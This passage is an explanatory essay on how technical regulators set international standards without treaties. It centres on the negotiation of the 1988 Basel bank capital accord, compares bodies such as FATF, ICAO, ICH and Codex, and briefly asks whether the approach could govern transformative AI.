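# International standard-setting by technical regulators: how shared rules for risky technologies are made and enforced without treaties, and whether the method can work for transformative AI

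## What international expert standard-setting is and why regulators use it

International expert standard-setting is a way of governing a risky activity across borders, usually without a treaty. Officials from the agencies that regulate the activity in each country meet in a standing committee, agree on a common technical rule, and then put it into force at home. The best-documented case is bank capital, the part of a bank's funding (mainly shareholders' money) that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Central banks and bank supervisors have had common minimum requirements for it since 1988, when they reached an accord in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Officials who deal with medicines, food, aircraft and money laundering have comparable bodies, though the one for aviation rests on a treaty.

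### Standards, soft law and treaties

In this field, a standard is a written rule or test that regulators from several countries agree to apply at home. A standard-setting body is a permanent international committee that writes and revises these standards. It aims for harmonisation, which means making national rules the same, or similar enough that a firm faces the same demands in each jurisdiction (a country, or a bloc such as the EU, that makes and enforces its own rules). These bodies mostly produce soft law, meaning international commitments that are neither binding under a treaty nor enforceable in court.

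On paper the commitments can look very weak. In the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the members accept that the Committee has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. They do promise to write its standards into domestic rules by a date the Committee sets, and to undergo reviews of how well they have done so. The standards are minimums, so a country may go further. If a country cannot copy a text word for word into its law, the Committee asks it to come as close as possible in substance and outcome. Ortino points out in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* that the Charter is not a treaty. The Committee also has no legal personality, and in law it is closer to a regular meeting than to an international organisation.

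Diplomats negotiate a treaty, legislatures in many countries must approve it, and the state is then bound by international law to comply. Some treaties, such as those on world trade, also provide a tribunal to rule on breaches. A bank supervisor who agrees to an international standard can commit only her own agency, and only to using the powers it already has. If the standard requires a new statute, she has to ask her country's legislature to pass one.

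Industry standards also differ in how they are enforced. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of national standards institutes. Its committees draw heavily on experts from companies, and they write specifications for matters such as the dimensions of shipping containers and quality management in factories. A company adopts an ISO standard because customers ask for it or because compatible parts sell better, and private auditors check compliance. By contrast, the officials who enforce Basel standards can restrict or close a bank. But governments sometimes make an ISO standard mandatory by writing it into law.

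### Harm abroad, and the reward for lax rules

Regulators give up the freedom to write rules alone partly because harm crosses borders. Banks, for example, lend heavily to each other. For banks in countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements, claims on other banks averaged about 58 percent of total assets between 1983 and 1997 (Simmons 2001, *The International Politics of Harmonization*). If one large bank cannot pay its creditors, they may be unable to pay theirs.

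In *Platform Responsibility Reforms*, Lupo-Pasini describes the problem a supervisor faces when a bank from country A runs branches in country B but answers only to A's rules. B's supervisor cannot control how much risk the bank takes, although creditors in B will lose money if it fails. Economists call such a cost, which falls on people outside the transaction, a negative externality. Acting alone, B's supervisor can only keep the bank out. Kapstein (1989) writes in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* that by the late 1980s, national rules had become largely ineffective for monitoring the safety of global banks.

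Lupo-Pasini also uses a "trilemma" from the economist Dirk Schoenmaker. Countries cannot keep full control of their own financial rules, let banks operate freely across borders, and have a stable financial system all at once. Countries that harmonise their rules give up some of that control.

The other reason is competition between jurisdictions. Capital requirements raise a bank's costs, or at least bankers generally believe they do. A country that requires less capital therefore gives its own banks an edge abroad and may attract foreign ones, which puts pressure on its neighbours to relax their rules too. Ortino calls this "competition in laxity". According to the Basel Committee's own history, the 1988 accord was meant both to make the banking system more stable and to remove a source of unequal competition.

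Some scholars oppose harmonised rules. Roberta Romano, as summarised by Lupo-Pasini, argues that common rules push firms into similar strategies, so every bank has the same weakness if the rule-makers misjudge a risk. If national rules differed, regulators could compete to find better ones. According to *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis*, a 2014 law review article, Northern Rock, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers all counted as fully compliant with the second Basel framework before they collapsed. This doesn't prove Romano right, since laxer national rules might have done worse, but it does show that a shared standard can be too weak in several countries at the same time.

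### Why some agreements hold by themselves

Whether a common rule lasts depends on what a country gains by breaking it. The two tables below show this for countries A and B, using payoffs from the same article. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; their sizes are only illustrative.

| Coordination problem | B uses disclosure form 1 | B uses disclosure form 2 |
|---|---|---|
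| **A uses disclosure form 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses disclosure form 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

| Competition problem | B keeps strict capital rules | B loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict capital rules** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A loosens its rules** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the coordination problem, the countries are choosing a form on which companies disclose information to investors. Each prefers the form its own companies already know, and they may argue over the choice for years. But once both use form 1, B's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it went back to form 2 alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Securities regulators solved a problem of this sort in 1998, when their international organisation, IOSCO, completed a common disclosure document for cross-border share offerings. The United States changed its requirements to match a year later. Coordination can still stall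 where switching is burdensome for a powerful country. The United States regulates insurance state by state, so a common insurance standard would mean rewriting at least fifty sets of rules.

The competition problem is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is strict, A gets 3 by loosening and 2 by staying strict. If B is loose, A gets 1 by loosening and 0 by staying strict. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 2, and each would have a reason to break an agreement to stay strict.

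But regulators meet repeatedly, which changes their incentives. Suppose each country keeps its rules strict as long as the other does, and loosens them permanently once it catches the other cheating. Let δ be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. An honest country earns 2 every year. A cheater earns 3 a year until its partner notices, after n years, and 1 a year from then on. A country does at least as well by staying honest as long as δⁿ is at least ½. If the partner notices within one year, a country need only value next year half as much as this one. If noticing takes five years, δ has to be at least 0.87, and a government facing an election would find it hard to give the future that much weight.

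Bank capital regulation has the same payoffs as the competition problem, and the reasoning in *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis* suggests that repeated dealings between countries do little to solve it. The rules are complicated and leave room for discretion, so breaches are hard to detect. When one country loosens its standards, all countries share the added risk, so none has enough at stake to make punishing it worthwhile.

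Simmons reads the same case differently. The United States and the United Kingdom dominated international finance, and once they had settled on a clear capital standard, other countries gained by copying it, because a bank with little capital looked like a risky partner. She quotes the governor of Australia's central bank, who said in 1995 that banks elsewhere risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions" if their countries did not follow. By the end of 1993, the internationally active banks of the G10, the group of rich countries that had founded the Committee, held more capital than the minimum, often much more. Many developing countries adopted the 8 percent ratio though they had no obligation to. Lupo-Pasini also thinks that reaching a common position is the hard part, and he notes that no national regulator has publicly tried to leave the accord. But by his own account,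 Japan agreed only after the United States threatened to shut Japanese banks out of its market. That looks more like a competition problem in which a powerful player changed the payoffs than a coordination problem.

The disagreement narrows if we separate the 8 percent requirement that countries copied from the calculation behind it. Anyone can see whether a country requires 8 percent, but it is much harder to see what its banks put into the calculation, because the capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets. A bank gets that total by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects its riskiness and adding up the results. Lupo-Pasini himself says that excessive flexibility in this calculation let banks get around the ratio before the 2008 crisis. Adopting the 8 percent requirement works like a coordination problem, but applying the calculation strictly remains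 a competition problem, so the calculation is the part of the accord that needs checking.

A country does not always benefit from copying other countries' rules, even for show. If it asks no questions about where deposits come from, it may attract more of them as its neighbours become stricter. In such cases, Simmons expects the dominant financial centre to put political pressure on the others, and to do so through an international body if the problem keeps moving from place to place.

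### Why regulators do without a treaty

Financial regulators rely on soft law, or non-binding rules, set by informal networks of their own officials (Verdier 2013). Trade and environmental negotiators have instead used binding treaties to sustain agreements that competition between countries would otherwise undermine. Simmons argues that treaties are too slow for finance because new products would overtake a long formal negotiation, and a detailed treaty would lose value during the years it takes to ratify. Ortino also cites speed and technical expertise, and adds that revising an existing informal arrangement is easier than replacing it with a new legal one.

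It's also unclear how much a treaty would help. A legal duty changes the payoffs in the table only if somebody detects and penalizes breaches, so a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement too.

Still, soft law has weaknesses. Ortino writes that countries face no formal penalty for departing from a Basel standard, so domestic interests find it easier to prevail when the standard is implemented. Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, reports a harsher criticism, that networks of regulators have little to offer wherever nations disagree. This probably goes too far, since Japan's disagreement did not prevent the 1988 accord. But Verdier observes that detailed bank capital rules long existed alongside negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies, which suggests that expertise and regular meetings are not enough on their own.

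### Five bodies compared

Outside banking, regulators have found different legal footings and different ways of making a standard matter.

| Body | Field | Members | Legal basis | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Bank capital and supervision | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions | Charter without legal force | Peer review (officials from other countries assess a member's rules) and market pressure |
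| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Money laundering, terrorist financing | 40 members (2024) | Mandate from ministers, no treaty | Peer review and public lists of weak jurisdictions |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Civil aviation | 193 states | Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty | Audits, and other states' power to refuse aircraft that fall below the standard |
| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | Medicines | More than 20 regulators and industry associations | Association under Swiss law | Market access (permission to sell): one set of test data serves several regulators |
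| Codex Alimentarius Commission | Food safety | 188 countries and the EU | Joint programme of two UN agencies | Benchmark in world trade disputes |

FATF has little legal foundation for a body with so much influence. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* traces it to a short paragraph in the economic declaration of the G7 summit in Paris in July 1989. Indonesia became FATF's 40th member (FATF, 2024), but the global network includes more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026).

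ICAO combines a binding treaty with flexible standards. The Chicago Convention binds its member states, and ICAO's governing council adopts technical standards under it. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard may keep its own practice if it notifies ICAO of the difference. The firm obligation is to disclose the difference, so that other countries know about it when that state's aircraft land there.

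Codex food standards are voluntary, but a separate trade agreement gives countries a reason to follow them. A country whose import rules conform to Codex has a ready defence if another country challenges those rules at the World Trade Organization. In the ICH, pharmaceutical associations are members alongside the regulators. They bring knowledge the regulators need, but their membership also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

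### The order of the work

Standard-setting in all these fields follows roughly the same steps. Somebody sets up the body and decides who belongs. The members negotiate what the rule should achieve and who bears the cost. Experts write it in terms a regulator can measure. Each jurisdiction then adopts it through its own legislation or rulemaking. Reviewers check whether practice matches the text, and other regulators, or the market, penalize failure heavily enough to enforce it. Finally, the members revise the standard when firms have found ways around it or the activity has changed. The steps overlap in practice, and a weak one can undo the rest. A vague text, for instance, leaves the reviewers with nothing definite to check.

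### Why the question arises for transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term applies however such a system works and whether or not it thinks as people do.

Both of the problems that led bank regulators to cooperate seem to apply to AI. A company can develop a model in one country and people can use or misuse it in another, so the second country bears risks it did not regulate. A government that wants its own developers to lead also has a reason to regulate them less strictly than its rivals regulate theirs, as in the lower-left cell of the competition table. AI also changes quickly, which is a reason not to wait for a treaty, so it's understandable that proposals for international AI bodies often borrow from finance and aviation. The comparison has limits, because bank supervisors already had powers over banks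 at home when they first met in Basel in 1975, while in most countries no agency yet has comparable powers over AI developers.

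## How the first bank capital accord was negotiated

The Basel Committee reached the 1988 accord thirteen years after its first meeting. Its members spent the early years on easier matters, and they agreed on capital quickly only after two of them had made their own deal.

### A bank failure and a first agreement

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank that had failed after speculating on foreign currencies. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks that day in exchange for dollars, and it closed before sending the dollars. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein 2024) traces the Basel Committee to this failure and to the collapse of Franklin National Bank in the United States the same year. Herstatt's closure showed that a small bank could cause losses on another continent, and that no agreement yet set out which country's supervisors were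 responsible for a bank's business abroad.

The G10 central bank governors decided in September 1974 to set up a standing committee, which first met in February 1975. Later that year it issued the Concordat, a paper that divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between the parent bank's supervisor (the "home" supervisor) and the supervisor in the country where the office was located (the "host"). The aim was to prevent any bank from escaping supervision altogether. In 1978 the Committee also proposed that home supervisors examine a banking group's accounts as a whole, including its foreign subsidiaries.

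None of this required any country's banks to raise money, which probably explains why it went smoothly. Agreeing on capital was harder. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) describes how far apart the members were at the start of 1975. Continental European countries tended to require a capital ratio weighted for risk, while the "Anglo-Saxon" countries had no formal ratio at all. Members also disagreed about subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other creditors. Germany did not count it as capital, while Luxembourg allowed it to make up as much as half of a bank's capital. The Committee recorded these differences but did not try to remove them.

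Supervisors in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, did more of the early technical work. After a 1977 directive, an EEC advisory committee designed a ratio for monitoring banks' capital against their assets, which were weighted at 0, 20 or 100 percent depending on their type, but it set no minimum. Some officials sat on both this committee and the one in Basel, so the idea spread easily between them. By the early 1980s regulators had a usable way to measure capital against risk but had not agreed to require any particular amount.

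### The debt crisis and the demand from Congress

Large banks had lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s. When Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, people began to doubt whether the banks could absorb the losses. The following year the US Congress debated whether to increase the American contribution to the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in such trouble. Congress used the debate to demand a review of capital requirements for large American banks. Because it feared that stricter rules would put those banks at a disadvantage, it also asked the regulators to seek similar rules abroad.

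In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, suggested to the governors in Basel a minimum capital requirement of 5 percent of a bank's total assets, with no weighting for risk. The governors rejected it. According to *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992), central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could become a global catastrophe, but not, at first, on what to do about it. The Committee continued to compare the capital of large banks under several definitions.

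In January 1986 the American regulators published their own proposal for a risk-weighted capital requirement. American banks protested that it would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, especially the Japanese, who operated with very little capital. By the mid-1980s Japanese banks accounted for more than a third of international lending. British bankers had the same complaint about Japanese competition in London.

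### Washington turns to London

The fullest account of what happened next is *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with regulators and bankers in Japan and Britain. The Americans could continue negotiating in Basel, impose a standard on their own banks alone, or extend it one at a time to countries with similar rules. They chose the last option and started with Britain.

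The Bank of England had its own reasons to be interested. London's financial markets were being deregulated in the "Big Bang", and the Bank wanted a way to deal with off-balance-sheet business, such as guarantees, that did not show up in a bank's reported assets. It also disliked the capital standard then taking shape in the EEC, which a joint position with Washington would help it resist.

Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began talks in autumn 1986. The two sides already weighted assets in similar ways but disagreed about what counted as capital. For example, the Americans accepted certain bonds that could convert into shares, which the British did not, while the British accepted some kinds of preferred stock that the Americans excluded. The negotiators solved this by creating two classes of capital. Instruments that both countries recognised counted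 without limit, and the disputed ones counted only up to a cap. They were adapting a method the Committee had used a few years earlier to compare banks across countries.

British and American regulators announced their agreement on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) attributes it to growing demands from international banks for supervisors to bring their systems together. But bankers were not satisfied. The president of the Bank of Boston complained that the deal left out a major part of world banking, including Japan, which had seven of the ten largest banks.

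### How the deal changed everyone else's choices

Until January 1987, a country that disliked a common standard could refuse it in Basel and carry on as before, as the governors had done with Volcker's proposal. After the bilateral deal, refusing no longer preserved the status quo, because the United States and Britain were going to have a joint standard anyway and they controlled access to New York and London.

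In the previous section's competition table, a country gains 1 by loosening its rules while its partner stays strict. Suppose that when it loosens them, its banks also lose access to New York and London. If that access is worth more than 1, the country does better by staying strict.

This works only if the country believes it could lose access. Lupo-Pasini credits the American threat with persuading Japan, but also says that expelling foreign banks was not feasible because local industries needed their money. Tamura reports that Japanese banks saw the US-UK proposal itself as a real threat of exclusion, which would have been a disaster for their foreign business. So the banks may have feared a step that the Americans would have hesitated to take, but the fear was enough to bring them to negotiate.

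The deal also put pressure on the Committee, which Amrein describes as facing a fait accompli. In April 1987 its members decided to move quickly towards a common standard based on the US-UK proposal, and they agreed on a text eight months later.

### Japan's terms

Japan's main demand was that banks be allowed to count as capital part of their unrealised gains, meaning the increase in value of shares that a bank owns and has not sold. Japanese banks held large amounts of shares in other companies, many bought long before at much lower prices. The US-UK proposal did not count these gains as capital. The banks wanted to include 70 percent of them, arguing that the gains had long served as a cushion against bad loans. At the April meeting the Americans and British replied that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital. Japan was isolated,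 and its Ministry of Finance withheld full commitment.

William Taylor led an American delegation to Japan in early June. The ministry showed the Americans what the US-UK formula implied for large banks in the three countries. Japanese banks had extremely low ratios, British banks had extremely high ones, and American banks were in between. Yet the credit rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to nine Japanese banks and, among the large American banks that Tamura lists, only to J.P. Morgan. The ministry argued that a formula so at odds with the market's opinion must be leaving something out. The argument was weaker than it looked, because the Japanese government had a policy of never letting a bank fail, which may have reassured Moody's more than the banks' own strength did. Even so, the Americans dropped their blanket opposition and hinted that some of the gains would count.

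At a Committee meeting in Brussels later that month, Japan accepted the plan in principle, and the members agreed on two tiers of capital. Tier 1 would consist of shareholders' equity and retained profits. Tier 2 would hold less reliable items, which the negotiators expected to include the unrealised gains. In August the Japanese bankers' federation dropped the 70 percent figure, announcing, "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible". Officials from the three countries met in London on 13 September and settled on 45 percent. After tax, Japanese banks kept 40 to 50 percent of the profit when they sold shares, so the figure was close to what a bank could have used to cover losses.

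Japan also won two smaller points. Its banks owned shares in one another, so the same money could count as capital at more than one bank. France and Britain deducted such holdings from a bank's capital. But American banks also held shares in other banks, and the Committee let each national regulator decide whether to deduct them. Japanese officials also asked for lower risk weights on loans backed by collateral, and the final text included part of this request.

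The Committee published its proposal in December 1987, took comments for six months, and released the accord in July 1988. The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, said they had set the 8 percent "by the seat of the pants". Nobody had derived it from an estimate of how much capital a safe bank needs. According to Amrein, earlier suggestions had been 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987, and most banks already held between 7 and 10 percent. The Japanese had expected a figure between 7 and 9 percent and did not object.

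| Country | Position in early 1987 | What it gave up | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unrealised gains are not capital | Accepted 45 percent of them in tier 2 | A minimum that applied to Japanese banks too |
| United Kingdom | The same, and opposed to the emerging EEC standard | The same concession on gains | An accord that the EEC largely copied into its own law |
| Japan | 70 percent of unrealised gains should count | 25 percentage points of its demand, and low capital as a competitive advantage | Gains in tier 2, discretion over banks' holdings in one another |
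| West Germany | No widening of the definition of capital | Accepted a broad tier 2 | A rule that tier 1 make up at least half of the required capital |

Japanese banks were broadly content because share prices were booming. An officer of Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank said it would advertise its capital ratio once it was well above 8 percent. Share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and then crashed. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that eleven large Japanese banks would have an average ratio of 8.12 percent if the Nikkei, the main index of Tokyo share prices, was at 22,500, and 7.40 percent, below the minimum, if it was at 18,500. The index hovered around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s, less than half its peak. The Americans and British had been right that share prices were too volatile, and the concession that brought Japan into the accord had made its banks' capital depend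 on them.

### Competing explanations

Political scientists disagree about why the accord came about. Kapstein argues that central bankers shared a view of the danger, and that the United States and Britain used their power to turn that view into a specific policy. If he is right, the members should have agreed early on the problem, stalled for a long time over the remedy, and converged quickly once the leading states backed one plan. Events from 1982 to 1987 closely fit this pattern. But the theory explains the content of the accord less well. The two leading states gave way on unrealised gains, the issue on which Japan had been isolated. The shared understanding was also rather limited, since the members never agreed on what counted as capital and put the disputed forms into tier 2.

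Oatley and Nabors (1998) see much less common purpose. In their view, American politicians were caught between voters who wanted safer banks after the debt crisis and banks that did not want to pay for them. An international rule let the politicians shift part of the cost to foreign competitors, mainly Japanese banks. They argue that the accord therefore offered no joint gains, and that Japan accepted it only because the United States used its financial market to rule out the status quo. If they are right, the push should have come from domestic politics, the burden should have fallen mostly on Japan, and Japan should have resisted until forced to accept. Congress's demand in 1983 and the complaints of American banks fit this account well. Japanese bankers took a similar view at the time, believing that the accord's real purpose was to slow their growth.

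Tamura's evidence from the Japanese side makes it harder to accept in full the theory that foreigners imposed the accord at Japan's expense. The Ministry of Finance had wanted Japanese banks to hold more capital for years, but they had not been complying with its guidelines. It worried that they were poor at managing risk because the government had always protected them. The ministry used the talks to put pressure on the banks, which took no part in them and relied on officials for news. Officials leaked selectively, warned that the terms might be severe, and encouraged the banks to raise capital in the meantime. The banks began doing so in April 1987 and issued about 10 trillion yen of shares over three years, which the boom made cheap. In 1992, after the crash, the ministry rejected bankers' calls to loosen the accord and wrote capital requirements into Japanese law for the first time,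 although its enforcement remained lenient.

Still, Oatley and Nabors are making a claim about income moving from Japanese banks to American ones, and a ministry can welcome a rule that costs its country's banks money. Their theory also concerns what American politicians intended, which the boom in Tokyo cannot disprove. The Japanese evidence does undermine the claim that nobody on the Japanese side gained.

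Singer (2004, 2007) argues that regulators want to keep legislators from interfering, which legislators will do if banks fail or if regulation seems to be making the industry lose business. Usually a regulator can set a capital requirement that avoids both problems. But when confidence in the banks falls while foreign competition is growing, any requirement high enough to reassure the public may be too high for the banks to stay competitive. The regulator can solve this by getting foreign regulators to impose the same requirement on their own banks. On this theory, regulators facing this dilemma would start the talks, and the others would be reluctant.

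The American case closely fits this pattern. The regulators proposed a stricter rule at home in January 1986, met resistance from the banks, and were negotiating with London by the autumn. Japan's banks were thriving and its ministry faced no comparable crisis, so Singer would expect the ministry to be reluctant, as it was at the April meeting. But Tamura finds that the ministry wanted tougher rules anyway, which Singer would not expect. The theory is also better at explaining who asks for a standard than who gets the standard they want.

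Singer best explains who began the talks and when. We need Kapstein's point about power to understand why the other countries followed, and the bargaining that Tamura describes to understand the terms Japan got.

### What a negotiator can take from the case

We can compare the accord with the failed attempt of 1984, which helps because a single success doesn't show which conditions were necessary. In 1984 the debt crisis had already begun, the Committee had the same member countries, and a powerful central banker was asking for a minimum, but the governors refused. A crisis seems to help mainly by giving regulators a domestic political mandate to ask banks for something costly. It does not produce international agreement, or at least not quickly, since the accord came six years after the debt crisis began.

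The size of the negotiating group also mattered. The Committee represented twelve countries, but two of them wrote the first draft and three settled the hardest issue. Those three had most of the world's largest banks and its main financial centres. A negotiator who can find such a group doesn't need to persuade everyone at once. But the group had to include Japan, because American bankers feared its competition most and would otherwise have had the same complaint as before.

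The main difference between 1984 and 1987 was that the United States and Britain had shown they would go ahead without the rest. A country with a less valuable market could not have made the same threat. Lupo-Pasini points out that Japanese banks needed access to America and Europe more than American and European banks needed access to Japan, which was hard for foreign banks to enter in any case. By September 1987 the Americans and British had also given Japan a reason to agree by offering terms that its banks expected to meet easily. They had a partner in Japan's Ministry of Finance, which wanted much of the result for its own purposes.

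## Choosing the members, the decision rule and the role of experts

The United States, Britain and Japan settled the hardest terms of the 1988 accord, and the rest of the Basel Committee accepted them. The Committee has since admitted many more countries and written down its procedure. But specialists from central banks and supervisory agencies still make the decisions, mostly in private. Critics say this arrangement allowed the largest banks to shape the second accord, Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004.

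### How the Basel Committee works

The Basel Committee's members are institutions, not states. A country's central bank belongs, and so does its bank supervisor if that is a separate agency. Each institution appoints one representative, who under the Committee's Charter should be senior enough to commit it, such as a deputy governor or head of supervision. Under the Charter, members are also expected to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests".

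The Committee generally meets only three times a year, so other groups do most of its work. Permanent groups of senior staff cover broad areas such as policy and standards, expert working groups support them, and temporary task forces handle specific tasks. A small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel organises their work. Most of its staff are on loan from member institutions, which keeps the secretariat close to the people who apply the rules but leaves the Committee with few experts whose careers don't depend on a national agency.

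*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) describes how a standard usually comes about. The request generally comes from the G20, a forum of large advanced and emerging economies, or from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators on its behalf. A working group of national regulators writes a draft, and the Committee publishes it. Anyone may comment, normally within 90 days, and the Committee publishes the comments unless the sender asks for confidentiality. It sometimes runs a quantitative impact study, which uses data from banks to estimate how the proposal would change the capital they must hold. The members then negotiate the final text.

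The Basel Committee's members decide by consensus, and according to Haselmann and colleagues they have never taken a vote. The Committee can't force a member to adopt a standard, so a country that lost a vote could ignore the result. Aviation regulators can vote because they have another way of dealing with dissent. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two thirds of ICAO's governing council can adopt a standard, and a state that cannot follow it may file a difference. In Basel, the others have to win over a member that dislikes a proposal, often by weakening the text.

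The Basel Committee sends its major decisions to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) for endorsement. The GHOS also appoints the Committee's chair for a three-year term, renewable once. In March 2026, it endorsed a review of the rules on banks' holdings of cryptoassets (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Its endorsement shows that the most senior officials support a decision, but they are not an outside check because they run the institutions that sit on the Committee.

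### From the G10 to 28 jurisdictions

The Committee began with twelve countries, and Spain joined in 2001. In November 2008 the G20's leaders called on the main financial standard-setters to review their membership, and in 2009 the Committee admitted large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India, along with Australia, South Korea and others. Another enlargement in 2014 brought it to its present size of 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. When choosing new members, it considers how much a country's banks matter to international financial stability.

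The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists more institutions for some jurisdictions than for others. The United States has four, while Brazil and India have one each. The EU and its member countries together have thirteen. The Committee doesn't vote, so extra seats don't bring extra votes, but they probably help a country to place its experts in working groups and make its case more often. The Bank for International Settlements has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings and services, so in practice Russia, one of the 28 jurisdictions, takes no part.

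Ortino sets out the aims of the 2009 enlargement. With more member countries, the standards might seem more legitimate and take better account of less influential members' needs, and those members might then apply them more consistently. He leaves open whether any of this will happen. The effect on compliance is hard to test because the Committee also introduced peer reviews of its members a few years later, and either change could explain an improvement.

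The drawback of enlargement is that more countries can hold up an agreement, but the larger Committee was not always slower. The old one announced its review of the 1988 accord in September 1998 and finished Basel II in 2004. The enlarged one published its main proposals for Basel III, the accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis, in December 2009 and the agreed text a year later. The crisis and a G20 deadline explain much of this speed, so we can't conclude that enlargement caused no delay. But the comparison suggests that pressure to agree affects speed more than the number of members does.

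Most countries that use Basel standards still have no seat on the Basel Committee. More than 100 countries have written Basel II into law. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of low- and lower-middle-income countries, finds that large banks and regulators there want to look good to foreign investors and supervisors, and that politicians want to attract foreign capital. All three therefore have strong reasons to adopt rules that others wrote. Non-members can comment on drafts but have no say in the final decision. Some, including Ghana, Peru and Vietnam, belong to a consultative group that hears about new initiatives early. Ortino notes that rules designed for advanced banking systems often suit poorer countries badly.

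### Universal membership and seats for industry

ICAO and Codex admit nearly every country. This makes sense especially in aviation, where an aircraft from any state may land in any other. Broad membership also makes it harder for a government to complain that outsiders wrote the rules. But members can still reject a standard after it is adopted. In 2012 Codex members voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, but the EU, which had opposed the limits, kept its ban on the drug. Small states may also lack the specialists to participate fully in technical work.

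The ICH, which harmonises the testing of medicines, gives the regulated industry a formal place. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists its founders in *ICH adds 14 new observers, adopts new guidelines*. They were the medicines regulators of the United States, Japan and the EU, together with one association of drug companies from each region. EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training text, and a handbook chapter from RAPS describe how a guideline moves from draft to adoption:

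1. A working group of experts from regulators and companies writes a technical document, and all of them must agree on it.
2. The ICH's assembly confirms that the experts agree. The regulators alone then adopt the document as a draft guideline and publish it for comment.
3. The working group discusses the comments, with the company experts still taking part. If one of them led the drafting, a regulator takes over.
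4. Only the regulators sign the final guideline.
5. Each jurisdiction puts the guideline into effect through its own procedures.

Companies therefore help write the text and can hold it up at the beginning, but they cannot approve it. This works partly because companies and regulators often want the same thing. A drug company saves money if one set of tests satisfies several regulators, as in the coordination problem in the first section. A bank that has to raise more capital usually sees only a cost, so giving banks a formal veto over the first draft of a capital rule would be riskier than giving drug companies one over a testing guideline. Even in medicines, companies may want cheap tests when patients want thorough ones, and patients' groups are not among the members.

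In October 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law and opened itself to more regulators and industry groups. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). To join and gain a vote on new guidelines, a regulator must already apply three core guidelines, take part in meetings and have a plan for applying the rest, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria and South Africa were admitted.

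| Design | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club of major markets (Basel) | Varies widely: nearly six years for Basel II, one year from proposals to text for Basel III | Strong on large international banks, weaker on poorer countries' needs | Weak among the many countries that adopt the rules without a seat |
| Near-universal membership (ICAO, Codex) | Tends to be slower, since more governments can object | Broad, but small states may have few specialists | Strong, though a narrow vote can leave many members unconvinced |
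| Industry beside regulators (ICH) | Can be quick when firms want a common rule: 16 months from published draft to adoption for a 2022 guideline on continuous manufacturing | Very strong, because companies run the tests | Depends on regulators keeping the final decision |

### The case for experts

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known argument that specialists influence governments in a 1992 article on "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. Haas argued that when a problem is new or complicated, governments often don't know what their own interests are, so they ask specialists, who explain the problem and narrow down the options. If specialists in several countries share causal beliefs, their governments will tend to move in the same direction.

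Haas had earlier studied pollution in the Mediterranean. Marine scientists and ecologists there gained positions in several governments, and the countries where they were most influential became the strongest supporters of controls. Banking fits the theory less well. Kapstein found that central bankers agreed on the danger of a bank run long before they agreed on a remedy.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that states increasingly deal with each other through their separate parts, with regulators working directly with foreign regulators and judges with foreign judges. These networks exchange information, help each other enforce their laws and harmonise rules. The officials who agree on a rule often have the power to apply it. They need no world government to supervise them, and they remain answerable to their governments at home.

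Slaughter's argument depends heavily on that last point, and bank capital is a hard case for it. Officials are answerable in practice only if somebody at home can understand what they have agreed to. Slaughter saw that regulators could escape scrutiny and wanted legislators to build networks of their own, but few legislators have the time or training to follow negotiations over risk weights.

### What technical language can hide

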